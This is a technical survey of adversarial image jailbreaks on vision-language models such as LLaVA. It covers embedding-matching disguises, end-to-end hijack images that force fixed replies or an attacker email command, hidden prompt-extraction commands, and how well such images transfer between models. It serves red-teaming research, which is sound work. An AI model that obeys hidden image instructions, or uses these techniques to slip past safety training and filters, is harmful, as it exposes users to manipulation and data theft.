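Shayegani and colleagues tried four ways of turning a harmful subject into a target embedding:

- a text embedding, which CLIP's text encoder produces from words that name the subject
- a picture of text, with the same kind of words drawn in an image that goes through the image encoder
- a picture of objects
- a picture that contains both objects and words.

For a target embedding h, they then solved

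minimise ‖f(x) − h‖

where f is CLIP's image encoder and x the image under construction. Squaring the distance gives the loss of the earlier attacks, and both have their minimum in the same place. The optimiser is Adam, a gradient method that adapts the size of its step for each pixel value. It stops when the distance falls below about 0.3, usually after 10 to 15 minutes on one modest graphics card. If the embeddings have length 1, a distance of 0.3 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.955.

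The published algorithm takes gradient steps but, unlike projected gradient descent, does not clip the result, so nothing keeps pixel values within 8 or 16 of the original. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Shayegani and colleagues used, Adam's first step moves nearly every value by about 0.1. On the scale of 0 to 255, that is about 25 if the calculation uses pixel values between 0 and 1, and about 7 if it uses CLIP's normalised values. Two steps in the same direction would exceed a limit of 8 in either case.

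The starting image can be an ordinary photograph, random noise or a white background. In one example, the target image shows a cyclist on a mountain road. LLaVA's description of the disguised image included the cyclist's backpack and helmet, but it also included the words "colorful, swirly" for the scene, so some of the surface pattern apparently reached the language model too.

These images hide the target but don't have to look like normal photographs. In the first version of the paper, Shayegani and colleagues wanted to hide the harmful subject from both people and automatic filters. The corresponding passage in the conference version mentions only automatic filters. Neither version measures how the images look to people, so the success rates below can't be compared directly with those of attacks that allow only small pixel changes.

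### 6,400 queries

The main experiment used two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, and eight categories of harm: sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, threatening hate, violence, graphic violence, self-harm and harassment. For each category, Shayegani and colleagues made eight images, two for each kind of target, and wrote two prompts. They ran each pairing of image and prompt 25 times on each model, for a total of 6,400 queries.

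| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of text | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of objects | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Each figure is an average over 800 answers. When the target was a text embedding, about six of LLaVA's 800 answers counted as successes. The other three targets worked in every category, and the combined picture's success rate ranged from 74% for self-harm to 98% for hate.

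The combined picture's small advantage on LLaVA is about 17 answers out of 800. Each category has only two images per target and two prompts, and 25 replies to the same input are much weaker evidence than replies to 25 different inputs. This is too little evidence to conclude that adding words to a picture of objects makes the model more likely to answer.

The choice of target may still affect what the model writes. Shayegani and colleagues used Perspective API, an automatic scorer, to rate the toxicity of LLaMA-Adapter V2's outputs. The average score was 2.28 for text embeddings, 33.21 for pictures of text, 36.26 for pictures of objects and 46.74 for pictures combining text and objects.

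The paper attributes the attack's lower success rates on LLaMA-Adapter V2 to the model's poorer understanding of images and warns against concluding that it is safer. The model's developers trained it on fewer captioned images and left out the stage that aligns image features with text. It also has a smaller language model, and the attack images for it were made using a different CLIP encoder, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

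Shayegani and colleagues are inconsistent about who judged the answers. In the main text, they write that three volunteers labelled the outputs without seeing the inputs or knowing the targets, and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the appendix, they write that they did all the labelling themselves because so much of the material was toxic. Volunteers who can't see the inputs have less opportunity to favour one kind of target than researchers who designed the attack. Biased labelling could explain a difference of a few percentage points, but not the gap between 0.7% and 85%.

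### The modality gap and two other explanations

Shayegani and colleagues attribute the failure of text embeddings to the modality gap. They speculate that the model treats an image whose embedding lies so far from those of real images as an unfamiliar kind of input, but they did not test this.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) measured the gap between text and image embeddings by comparing prompts with pictures of the same prompts. It used JinaCLIP, another pair of encoders with a shared space. Even when the pictures showed the words in large, clear type, the average distance between a picture and its own text was 1.09, a cosine of about 0.41. An image within 0.3 of a text embedding would be much closer to it than a legible picture of the same words.

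For captioning, Zhao and colleagues blamed overfitting to one encoder. That explanation doesn't fit LLaVA here, because Shayegani and colleagues used the same type of CLIP encoder as LLaVA, and picture targets worked through it. The modality gap could still explain both failures. It would encourage overfitting, and it would also produce embeddings unlike those of real images, the only kind LLaVA's connector and language model were trained on.

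A third possibility is that the attack on text embeddings matches the wrong CLIP output. A sentence can be compared only with CLIP's summary vector, but LLaVA uses the patch tokens instead. An image could therefore match the sentence closely while its patch tokens carried almost nothing about the subject. Picture targets don't have this limitation, because a picture has its own patch tokens to match. The paper is unclear about which output the attack used for pictures. Its equations define these targets as the output of LLaVA's connector, but its algorithm compares CLIP embeddings directly.

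If the attack matched only summary vectors in both cases, the 85% for picture targets would show that enough of the subject reaches the patch tokens anyway, and the modality gap would be the better explanation. If it matched patch tokens for pictures, the comparison changed both the kind of target and the output being matched. Repeating the picture attack separately for each output would settle this.

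### Hidden instructions

The same technique can target someone who uses a chat model for ordinary work. An attacker puts a disguised image on a website or in an email, and the victim's model later processes it along with a harmless request. Shayegani and colleagues tested three requests: a cover letter, a message asking someone to buy groceries, and an email asking a boss for a day off. They counted an attempt as successful if the model completed the writing task and included the hidden content in the text.

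The split jailbreaks worked on LLaVA in 75% of trials when the target was a picture of objects, 80% when it was a picture of text, and 81% when it combined both. On LLaMA-Adapter V2 the figures were 36%, 40% and 42%. These results come from 1,350 queries with 27 images, none of which had a text embedding as its target.

In these trials the image supplied a subject, not a command. The model wrote about what it interpreted the picture as showing, as it would with any picture attached to a writing task. The attack is therefore closer to Zhao and colleagues' false captions than to taking control of the model.

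Shayegani and colleagues also disguised pictures of actual commands and asked the models to read the text in the image. They ran each command 100 times at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the replies are. The results on LLaVA varied widely:

| Hidden command | Low temperature (0.1) | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop writing | 79% | 21% |
| Speak like a pirate | 62% | 12% |
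| Output an end-of-text marker | 14% | 5% |
| Reveal the initial prompt | 3% | 0% |

LLaMA-Adapter V2 followed no command in more than 12% of trials.

Even the two high figures may overstate how often LLaVA followed the commands. In the published example of the command never to stop, LLaVA's output described the image as containing the word "ring" and repeated the word over and over. Language models often fall into such loops at low temperature without being instructed to. One of the pirate pictures contained pirate exclamations as well as the command, so LLaVA could also have produced pirate talk just by elaborating on the text. LLaVA almost never revealed its initial prompt, which is harder to do by accident.

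Even when Shayegani and colleagues gave the models the plain instruction image, without a disguise, the models could usually read it but were much less likely to act on it. The paper gives no rate for this. They attribute it to training, in which the models learned to describe images and to follow instructions given as text. They also found commands harder to encode than objects, since CLIP had learned mostly from pictures of physical things. Encoding worked well for words such as "bike" and "pirate" but not for "happy" and "talking". How often a word appeared in the training data probably mattered too, because "gun" worked better than "pistol".

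### What the disguise adds

An attack succeeds only if the disguised image conveys its subject to the language model and the model then answers a request about that subject. Only the first condition depends on embedding matching.

Shayegani and colleagues' own results suggest that the second is where safety training fails. They report that the undisguised target images also jailbroke the models "reliably" with the same kind of vague prompt. In two of their examples, on phishing and identity theft, the plain picture of text succeeded and the disguised version failed, because the optimiser couldn't hide such an abstract subject. A disguised image that matched its target perfectly on the vectors LLaVA receives would do exactly as well as the target, but an imperfect match will usually do worse.

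The failed images matched to text embeddings are a useful control, although Shayegani and colleagues don't present them as one. They were made with the same optimiser and paired with the same prompts, but fewer than 1% led to a harmful answer. So neither the vague prompts nor the optimised noise was enough, and the model also had to recognise the subject from the image.

The main experiment has no success rate for the undisguised images, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the 87% is due to the disguise. The evidence suggests that the disguise does little or nothing to make the model comply, and that it helps by getting the image past a person or filter that would have stopped the original.

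Shayegani and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, two chatbots that accepted images in 2023. Both had filters that stopped the conversation when they received the original harmful pictures. The disguised pictures passed the filters, but the chatbots then misdescribed them, in one case as a glazed donut on a table. Shayegani and colleagues didn't know which encoders the two products used, and they concluded that without this knowledge the outcome is nearly random. The first version of their abstract emphasised the danger to closed models that contain CLIP, but they removed that claim from the conference version.

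A filter that compares embeddings instead of pixels could in principle detect a disguised image, since its embedding is nearly the same as its target's. Shayegani and colleagues tested this by comparing drug-related images with ten general phrases that ChatGPT suggested. The cosine similarities were 0.16 to 0.22, versus 0.29 to 0.35 for a precise description of the target. With the general phrases, a threshold of 0.21 would catch some of the images but also flag many innocent pictures about medicine, and a threshold of 0.29 would miss all the drug-related images. Adding a term to the loss lowered the similarity further, but it also reduced the attack's average success on a set of drug-related prompts from 87.6% to 66.8% on LLaVA.

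### Lower success in a later re-run

In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) ran the compositional attack as a baseline on two large sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and SafeBench. They compared it with typed requests and with FigStep, which shows the model an image of the request written as plain text, along with a harmless typed prompt. The table gives their results on the 500 SafeBench questions. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged that at least one of five replies contained harmful content. They ran two versions of the compositional attack, and the table shows the more successful one.

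| Victim | Typed request | Compositional attack | Plain picture of text | Con Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 32.6% | 28.8% | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 23.8% | 41.8% | 82.6% | 86.6% |
| InternVL, 13B | 18.8% | 28.8% | 36.4% | 43.4% |
| InternVL, 34B | 14.6% | 33.2% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 10.8% | 45.0% | 69.2% | 74.8% |

The compositional attack did worse than a plain picture of text on every model. On the smaller LLaVA, it did slightly worse than typing the request. Across both sets of requests, its success rate ranged from 22% to 45%, at most about half the rate Shayegani and colleagues had reported for LLaVA.

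The real gap is larger, because the 2023 study scored single replies, while Geng and colleagues kept the best of five. If the five replies are independent, a best-of-five rate of 45% means a single reply succeeds between 11% and 45% of the time. The rate is 11% if all requests are equally hard, and 45% if some requests always succeed and the rest never do.

Geng and colleagues suggest that splitting a request can change or weaken its meaning, and that the model may struggle to interpret a complicated picture. The choice of requests probably matters too. Shayegani and colleagues wrote their own prompts about subjects that can be pictured, whereas a general collection contains many requests about abstract acts, which their method already handled poorly. The two tests also used different victim models and judges. The re-run is therefore better evidence that the attack doesn't extend to arbitrary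 requests than that the original figures were wrong.

FigStep's plain pictures of text succeeded about two and a half times as often as disguised images on the smaller LLaVA and about twice as often on the larger one, which suggests that the disguise lowers the success rate. The comparison isn't exact, because FigStep puts the whole request into the picture, while the compositional attack puts in only the subject.

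### Matching an instruction in the language model's own space

Con Instruction, Geng and colleagues' own attack, puts the entire request into the image instead of splitting it between image and text. It also uses a different kind of text target, the vectors that the language model stores for each piece of a word in the instruction. These vectors occupy the same space as the connector's output, so the attack can adjust the image until some of the image tokens that leave the connector lie close to them.

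A typical instruction has only about 12 tokens, so the attack matches them to just the last 12 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens. This position worked better than others in preliminary tests. The loss combines Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. On SafeBench, with the smaller LLaVA and no typed prompt, the combined loss succeeded in 33.2% of cases, while Euclidean distance alone succeeded in 1.6% and cosine similarity alone in 2.6%.

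The attacker needs the connector and the table of word vectors as well as the vision encoder, but not the layers of the language model. The image starts as random noise and isn't optimized to look like a photograph. The method therefore hides instructions from text filters, but the image wouldn't fool a person expecting an ordinary photograph.

With no typed prompt, Con Instruction succeeded on 74.2% of AdvBench requests to the larger LLaVA, which answered only 2.7% of the same requests when they were typed. An attack with a text target can therefore work. This doesn't disprove the modality-gap explanation, because the gap concerns CLIP's shared space, which Con Instruction never uses. But it does show that the 2023 failure came from the particular text embedding, which LLaVA never receives, rather than from a general obstacle to making an image stand for words.

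Some of the higher success rates in the table depend on an added typed prompt that frames the answer as fiction. With this prompt, the larger LLaVA gave harmful answers in 21.2% of cases on AdvBench when the request was typed and 81.3% when it was in the image. Geng and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell safe from unsafe requests using the model's internal activity. At its best layer, it correctly classified 87.2% of typed requests but only 72.4% of requests in images, so the model apparently represents harm less clearly when the request is in an image.

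The larger LLaVA model refused more typed requests than the smaller one, but more image attacks succeeded against it. It recognised the hidden instruction in 91.7% of AdvBench cases, compared with 42.7% for the smaller model. Better image understanding makes such attacks more effective unless safety training also improves.

### Models with safety training for images

In 2023, Shayegani and colleagues called for safety training that covers the whole model, not only its text input. Geng and colleagues tested one version of this by further training the models they attacked on VLGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless image requests with suitable answers. With the fictional framing, Con Instruction's success rate on AdvBench fell from 81.3% to 45.2% on the larger LLaVA and from 76.3% to 26.2% on Qwen-VL. VLGuard helped on all five models, but at least a quarter of the attacks still worked.

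Such training may not need images. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) compares several training methods, with the compositional jailbreak as one of the tests. One of the methods, unlearning, trains a model away from harmful answers. Unlearning with text alone reduced the success of attacks that combine images and text more than unlearning with both did. This is plausible for a model like LLaVA, where image tokens and words enter the same language model. Training that makes the model less able to write a harmful answer should help whether the request came through text or an image. The result also qualifies the premise of the 2023 attack, because it shows that safety training on text can protect against attacks that use images, even if the training LLaVA had at the time did not.

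Experiments on commercial models in 2026 show that this premise has weakened. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave four models 1,000 adversarial prompts, both as typed text and as plain pictures of the text, with the providers' separate guardrails turned off. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed prompts and at most 7.7% of the pictures, depending on the type size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 46.6% and 21.6%. The difference was smaller for Mistral-Large-3 (85.0% and 75.5%) and negligible for the open model Qwen3-VL-4B (48.9% and 48.2%).

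Some of that difference comes from the choice of prompts. Almost a quarter of them contained strings that an optimiser had tuned to work as typed text. These lost most of their effect as images, with GPT-4o's compliance falling from 76.4% to 4.9%. But ordinary written jailbreaks also worked less often as images, with compliance falling from 10.1% to 2.2% for GPT-4o and from 42.8% to 21.0% for Claude.

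In October 2026, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues) found a similar pattern in tests of five models on 313 harmful requests. FigStep's plain pictures of text succeeded in 0% of cases on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma-3-4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open model trained to reason before it answers. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were no longer their developers' latest models by then.

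Splitting the request still worked on both models. Chen and colleagues also tested CS-DJ, which doesn't use embedding matching. It breaks a request into three parts, shows them as text in separate tiles and surrounds them with nine unrelated pictures. It succeeded in 28% of cases on GPT-4o and 32% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-4o, the typed request alone succeeded in 1.3% of cases, and adding an unrelated harmless image reduced that to zero. CS-DJ's typed prompt differs from FigStep's, so the split may not be the only reason it did better. Still, these models refused harmful requests much more often when they could read them in one piece than when they had to put them together.

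A disguise can also help a request get past the model's own safety training. GPT-4o refused plain pictures of text but complied with 81% of requests when the picture showed the words in mirror writing and the prompt explained how to decode them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 2%. Shayegani and colleagues' disguise has a different purpose. A perfect match gives the language model the same input as the undisguised picture, so it would not make the model any less likely to refuse.

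Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, observed this on GPT-4o. They started with 50 pictures of harmful prompts in type so small that the model could rarely read it. They then used four open encoders to bring each picture's embedding closer to the prompt's, changing each pixel value by up to 32. Failures to read the text fell from 35 to 10, but GPT-4o refused most of the requests that the changes had made legible, so refusals rose from 10 to 28. Only one attack succeeded.

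Some conditions gave different results. When larger text was turned on its side, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals fell from 27 to 19 out of 50, and 11 attacks succeeded. With heavily blurred text, 14 succeeded. Balakrishnan and Mendapara had chosen pictures that failed on both GPT-4o and Claude the first time, so some might have succeeded if resubmitted unaltered. Mistral-Large-3 had already complied with most of the sideways pictures, and the same treatment reduced success from 78% to 72%.

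## Attacking the encoder alone or the whole model: the comparison since 2023

The attack in Con Instruction does not need the language model's layers. Since 2023, other researchers have attacked models end to end by computing gradients through those layers. In these attacks, the attacker chooses the words of the reply rather than the content of the picture.

### Where the gradient travels

The attacker picks a reply, split into pieces of words y₁ to y_T, and a question q that a user might ask, and then solves

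minimise −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the next piece. The sum is small when the model is very likely to write the whole chosen reply. At each position, the attacker feeds in the chosen reply so far rather than the model's own output, a technique called teacher forcing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Hijacking* that without it, the gradient would have to run back through the model's writing one piece at a time, which would take far more computation.

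Both routes finish with the same step through the encoder. With f for the encoder and M for the connector, the gradients at the pixels are

encoder-only: J_fᵀ · 2(f(x + δ) − f(t))

end-to-end: J_fᵀ · J_Mᵀ · g

J_f and J_M are the Jacobians of the encoder and the connector, and g is the gradient of the loss at the language model's input. Computing g requires a forward and a backward pass through every layer of the language model. An encoder-only attacker can skip both passes, because the embedding only has to move towards the target.

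But g also directs the perturbation budget to the image tokens that affect the reply, because it is large for those tokens and near zero for the rest. This could be an advantage on LLaVA-1.5, because Zhang and colleagues found little overlap between the patches that matter to CLIP and those that matter to the reply. The drawback is that g depends on one language model, one connector and one question.

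### Image Hijacks and its forerunners

Schlarmann and Hein attacked the whole model end to end in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023). According to Zini, Addad and Kapusta's *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), they attacked OpenFlamingo, sometimes to produce a chosen output and sometimes only to spoil the answer (an untargeted attack). Mei, Wang and colleagues later ran the untargeted version on LLaVA-1.5 in *VEAttack* (2025). It lowered the model's score for captioning COCO photographs from 115.5 to 3.1 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people.

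In the same year, Carlini and colleagues got MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter to produce toxic text, and Qi and colleagues optimised a single image that made a model comply with many different harmful requests. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) lists both attacks in its survey of the field.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, tested the widest range of goals. Their victim was a version of LLaVA with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They imagined an assistant that reads web pages and can send email, and tried to make it do four things:

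- write one exact sentence with a link, whatever the user asks
- write a command that emails the user's text to the attacker
- comply with harmful requests
- answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

For the sentence and the email command, they summed the loss over 52,000 ordinary instructions so that one image would work with any question. They trained each image for up to 12 hours on an A100 graphics card and tested it on 1,000 new instructions.

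| Largest change per pixel value | Exact sentence | Email command | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

Bailey and colleagues report that all four attacks passed 80%, but this counts the best result for each attack, and no single setting had all four above 80%. The false-fact attack needed an unrestricted image, and at a budget of 8 it worked on one of the 20 test questions. The jailbreak did worse without a limit on the image than with one. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the image overfitted to the training replies, which only agree to help, so the model repeated the agreement and never answered the request.

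The false fact required a different kind of target because few questions mention the Eiffel Tower. Most of the model's replies would be the same with or without the false fact, so they would provide no training signal. Bailey and colleagues therefore gave the model the false statement as typed text and recorded the probabilities of all possible next words. They then optimised the image to reproduce those probabilities without the typed text. The false statement shifts the probabilities slightly even when the most likely word stays the same, and the image is trained on those shifts.

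They had first tried a method closer to embedding matching, moving the image's embedding close to that of the typed statement. This failed in informal tests, as it had for an earlier group, and they blamed the modality gap. Con Instruction later avoided this problem by matching word vectors at the connector's output, with no limit on the pixel changes.

### Memory and time

The encoder is a small part of a chat model. It made up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked, and it makes up 0.9% in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Attacking only the encoder therefore uses less memory. In Zini and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Granite-Vision-3.2-2B on an H100 card with 80 GB of memory, the end-to-end attack used about 35 to 38 GB (44% to 47% of the card's memory), while the encoder-only attack used about 10 to 13 GB (13%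 to 16%).

On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds to produce an image, while the end-to-end attack ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. These times don't give a speed ratio because the end-to-end attack has no finishing time, and Bailey and colleagues' results show that a well-tuned end-to-end attack does succeed.

Mei and colleagues provide a better comparison, since they attacked the same model on the same tasks by both routes. Their own attack is the untargeted form of embedding matching, with cosine similarity as the loss:

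minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The table shows results on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. The hours are for a whole dataset.

| Attack | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Hours | TextVQA accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 1.3 | 37.1% | 0.4 |
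| End-to-end, Auto-PGD | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1% | 22.7 |
| End-to-end, Schlarmann and Hein | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0% | 37.8 |
| Encoder only, budget 4, 100 steps | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1% | 6.7 |
| Encoder only, budget 8, 50 steps | 5.5 | 5.3 | 9.4% | 4.1 |

Mei and colleagues report an eightfold saving in time, but that figure comes from a run with half the steps and twice the budget of their standard attack. At 100 steps, the number they use to match the end-to-end attacks, the saving on captions is about fivefold against Schlarmann and Hein's method and threefold against Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The end-to-end times are estimates scaled up from a subset of the images.

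Schlarmann and Hein's attack did the most damage, especially on TextVQA, where no correct answers remained, but it uses the correct captions or answers and must be rerun for each task. At a budget of 4, Mei and colleagues found that images Auto-PGD had optimised to spoil captions only slightly reduced question-answering performance, and vice versa. The encoder-only attack uses no labels, and the same set of images can be used for every task.

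### The patch tokens against the summary vector

In the same experiments, Mei and colleagues attacked CLIP's summary vector and its patch tokens, separately and together, at a budget of 2. LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 115.5 to 43.6 when they attacked the summary vector, to 10.8 when they attacked the patch tokens, and to 22.0 when they attacked both. Attacking the summary vector therefore also disturbs the patch tokens, but attacking the patch tokens directly is much more effective, and adding the summary vector to the loss only diverts part of the budget.

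The choice of loss mattered even more. When the attack used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity on the patch tokens, the score fell only to 46.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that a few dimensions can dominate the Euclidean distance, and that the connector may be insensitive to them.

They also prove that such changes must reach the language model. If the connector is a single matrix W and the patch tokens change by at least Δ, then the connector's output changes by at least σ_min(W)·Δ, where σ_min is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. The proof requires σ_min to be above zero, so that the connector doesn't erase any direction. It applies to the connector of the first LLaVA but not to the two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, the version they tested. It also guarantees only that the language model's input changes, and a changed input can still produce the same answer.

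These are all untargeted results, and the same ranking of losses may not hold for an attack that aims at a particular picture.

### An exact sentence or a general subject

Zini and colleagues measured how much harder the targeted version is. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with other photographs and minimised the squared distance between the encoder's outputs for each pair. They then used a small language model to judge whether the victim model's description of the altered image matched the target.

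Zini and colleagues' smallest budget was 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that budget, the targeted attack succeeded on 41% of pairs with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision. The untargeted attack succeeded on at least 93% of images with every model. Their results don't include random noise of the same size, which would be the natural baseline for the untargeted attack because a strict judge may find differences between any two descriptions.

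Quadrupling the budget raised the targeted success rate to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL but changed little on the other models. The limit may have been the number of steps, since Zini and colleagues ran 50, whereas Salman and colleagues needed 3,000 or more to match an embedding closely. On Phi-3.5-Vision even the largest budget made no difference, although the untargeted attack worked well, so the perturbation clearly reached the encoder. The targeted attack may have failed because it matched a different output from the one the language model uses. Zini and colleagues report having to adapt their code to each model to reach the right layer.

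Bailey and colleagues' end-to-end attack reached 99% for an exact sentence at a budget of 8, far above these rates, but the gap is weak evidence that the end-to-end route is stronger because the two experiments differ so much. Bailey and colleagues spent up to 12 hours on one image and could choose the best of many checkpoints, while Zini and colleagues spent minutes on each of 1,000 random pairs. The experiments also used different victim models and success criteria.

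It is more certain that the two attacks differ in which outputs they can target. An encoder-only attacker can only match an embedding that some picture would produce. No ordinary photograph makes LLaVA answer every question with the same web link, so the attacker has no such photograph's embedding to copy. The nearest substitute is a picture of a written command, but Shayegani and colleagues' disguised commands worked unreliably on LLaVA. An end-to-end attacker doesn't need a target picture, because the loss is defined directly on the desired words.

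### When the user asks something else

That loss also depends on a question, and an attacker who leaves an image on a website doesn't know what users will ask about it. Wang and colleagues optimised each image with one question so that the model would give a fixed reply, such as a polite refusal. They then tested the images with the same question, similar questions, and questions unrelated to the picture.

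| Attack and question | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, same question | 69.2% | 92.8% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, similar questions | 52.0% | 34.1% | 12.2% |
| Ordinary PGD, unrelated questions | 23.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Attention Hijacking, same question | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% |
| Attention Hijacking, similar questions | 86.0% | 97.1% | 79.0% |
| Attention Hijacking, unrelated questions | 67.4% | 95.7% | 66.2% |

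Wang and colleagues examined attention weights in InternVL-2.5 to find out why ordinary attacks failed. These weights determine how much each piece of the reply draws on each input token. During optimisation, some attention heads in the middle layers began to draw mostly on the image. They still did so when the attack worked on a new question, but drew mostly on the text again when it failed.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the end-to-end loss. For each layer, head and piece of the chosen reply, let A_img be the average attention to the image tokens and A_txt the average attention to the text tokens. The penalty is

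max(0, r − A_img / (A_txt + τ))²

where r is the ratio the attacker wants and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty disappears once the image tokens receive r times as much attention as the text. Wang and colleagues also made the step size shrink during the attack, which probably explains part of the improvement on the original question, but a steadier optimiser alone seems unlikely to account for a rise from 3.5% to 95.7% on unrelated ones.

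Bailey and colleagues solved the same problem without manipulating attention. They trained on thousands of instructions, and at a budget of 32 the model replied with their exact sentence to all 1,000 new instructions. Sensitivity to the question therefore comes from training on a single question rather than from attacking end to end, though training on many instructions takes a lot of computation.

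An encoder-only attack on LLaVA can't overfit to a particular question, because the image tokens are the same whatever the user types. The question can still reduce the attack's effect. In Mei and colleagues' tests at a budget of 4, LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell by 94%, but its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, fell only from 74.5% to 38.4%. They found that the model's replies drew more on the typed text in question answering than in captioning. Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from guessing, since a model can often answer a yes-or-no question correctly without seeing the image.

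### Jailbreak images that stay with their model

Nearly all of these results assume that the attacker has the victim's own weights. Bailey and colleagues trained an image to make LLaVA produce the exact sentence, but it succeeded 0% of the time on BLIP-2, as did an image trained on BLIP-2 and shown to LLaVA. They then trained one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It worked on 99.8% of instructions with LLaVA, 80.6% with InstructBLIP and none with BLIP-2.

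Schaeffer and colleagues looked for transfer on a much larger scale. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built by systematically combining vision encoders and language models. They optimised 512 × 512 pixel images, with no limit on the changes, to make harmful replies likely. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the replies were.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that every image they optimised against a single model jailbroke that model, usually within 500 steps. Almost none affected another model, regardless of whether the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, or whether the language model had gone through safety training. They then optimised images against eight models at once. This took about as many steps as attacking one, and the images worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

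They found that attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. Four of their models started with the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and differed only in the amount of extra training data. An image made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

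In one failed case, images made for a model that skipped LLaVA's first training stage, which trains only the connector, had no effect on a counterpart that went through it, even though both began with identical parts. Attacking eight closely related models together gave almost full success on the other targets, but not on that counterpart. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image features enter the language model is critical to transfer.

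They also suggest that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A 20-token text suffix has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible values, while an image of the size they used has about 10 to the power of two million. A budget of 8 allows 17 choices for each pixel value, which still leaves about 10 to the power of 970,000 images. But attackers of image classifiers have comparable freedom, and their images often transfer, so the number of possible images can't be the whole reason.

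### A claim of successful transfer

A few months earlier, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) had reported the opposite in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They optimised images end to end on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and tested them with 100 new harmful requests. They report success rates of 59% on both mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA.

These totals include three kinds of reply: direct harmful answers, answers that partly describe the image, and replies that only repeat the request. Direct answers made up 25 of the 59 points on MiniGPT-v2 and 6 of the 33 on InstructBLIP. All the successes on mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA were direct answers. The totals also combine two images from separate runs. A single image averaged 42% on mPLUG-Owl2 and 21% on LLaVA.

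Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection is that Niu and colleagues give no success rates for these models without the attack. When they gave LLaVA one of the published example requests with no image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer. They also put the usual rate of harmful answers without an attack at around 25%, close to what Niu and colleagues report for LLaVA, so the LLaVA result is little evidence that the attack works.

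Some of Schaeffer and colleagues' other objections are weaker. They suggest that Niu and colleagues may have started from pictures of dangerous objects, which would make related replies more likely, but Niu and colleagues describe starting this kind of attack from a plain grey image. Schaeffer and colleagues also write that the scoring counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, whereas Niu and colleagues write that they counted irrelevant replies as failures.

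The 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 is too far above 25% to dismiss on these grounds, but without a baseline for that model, we can't tell how much of it the image caused. Transfer to MiniGPT-v2 would be less surprising, because that model comes from the same family as the surrogates and shares its language model, Llama 2, with one of them.

Qi and colleagues' attack looks no better than no attack when its image is used on other models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, re-ran the attack and tested the resulting image on five other models with AdvBench requests. The models complied with 5.6% of the requests, compared with 6.0% without an attack.

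### Why altered perceptions travel further

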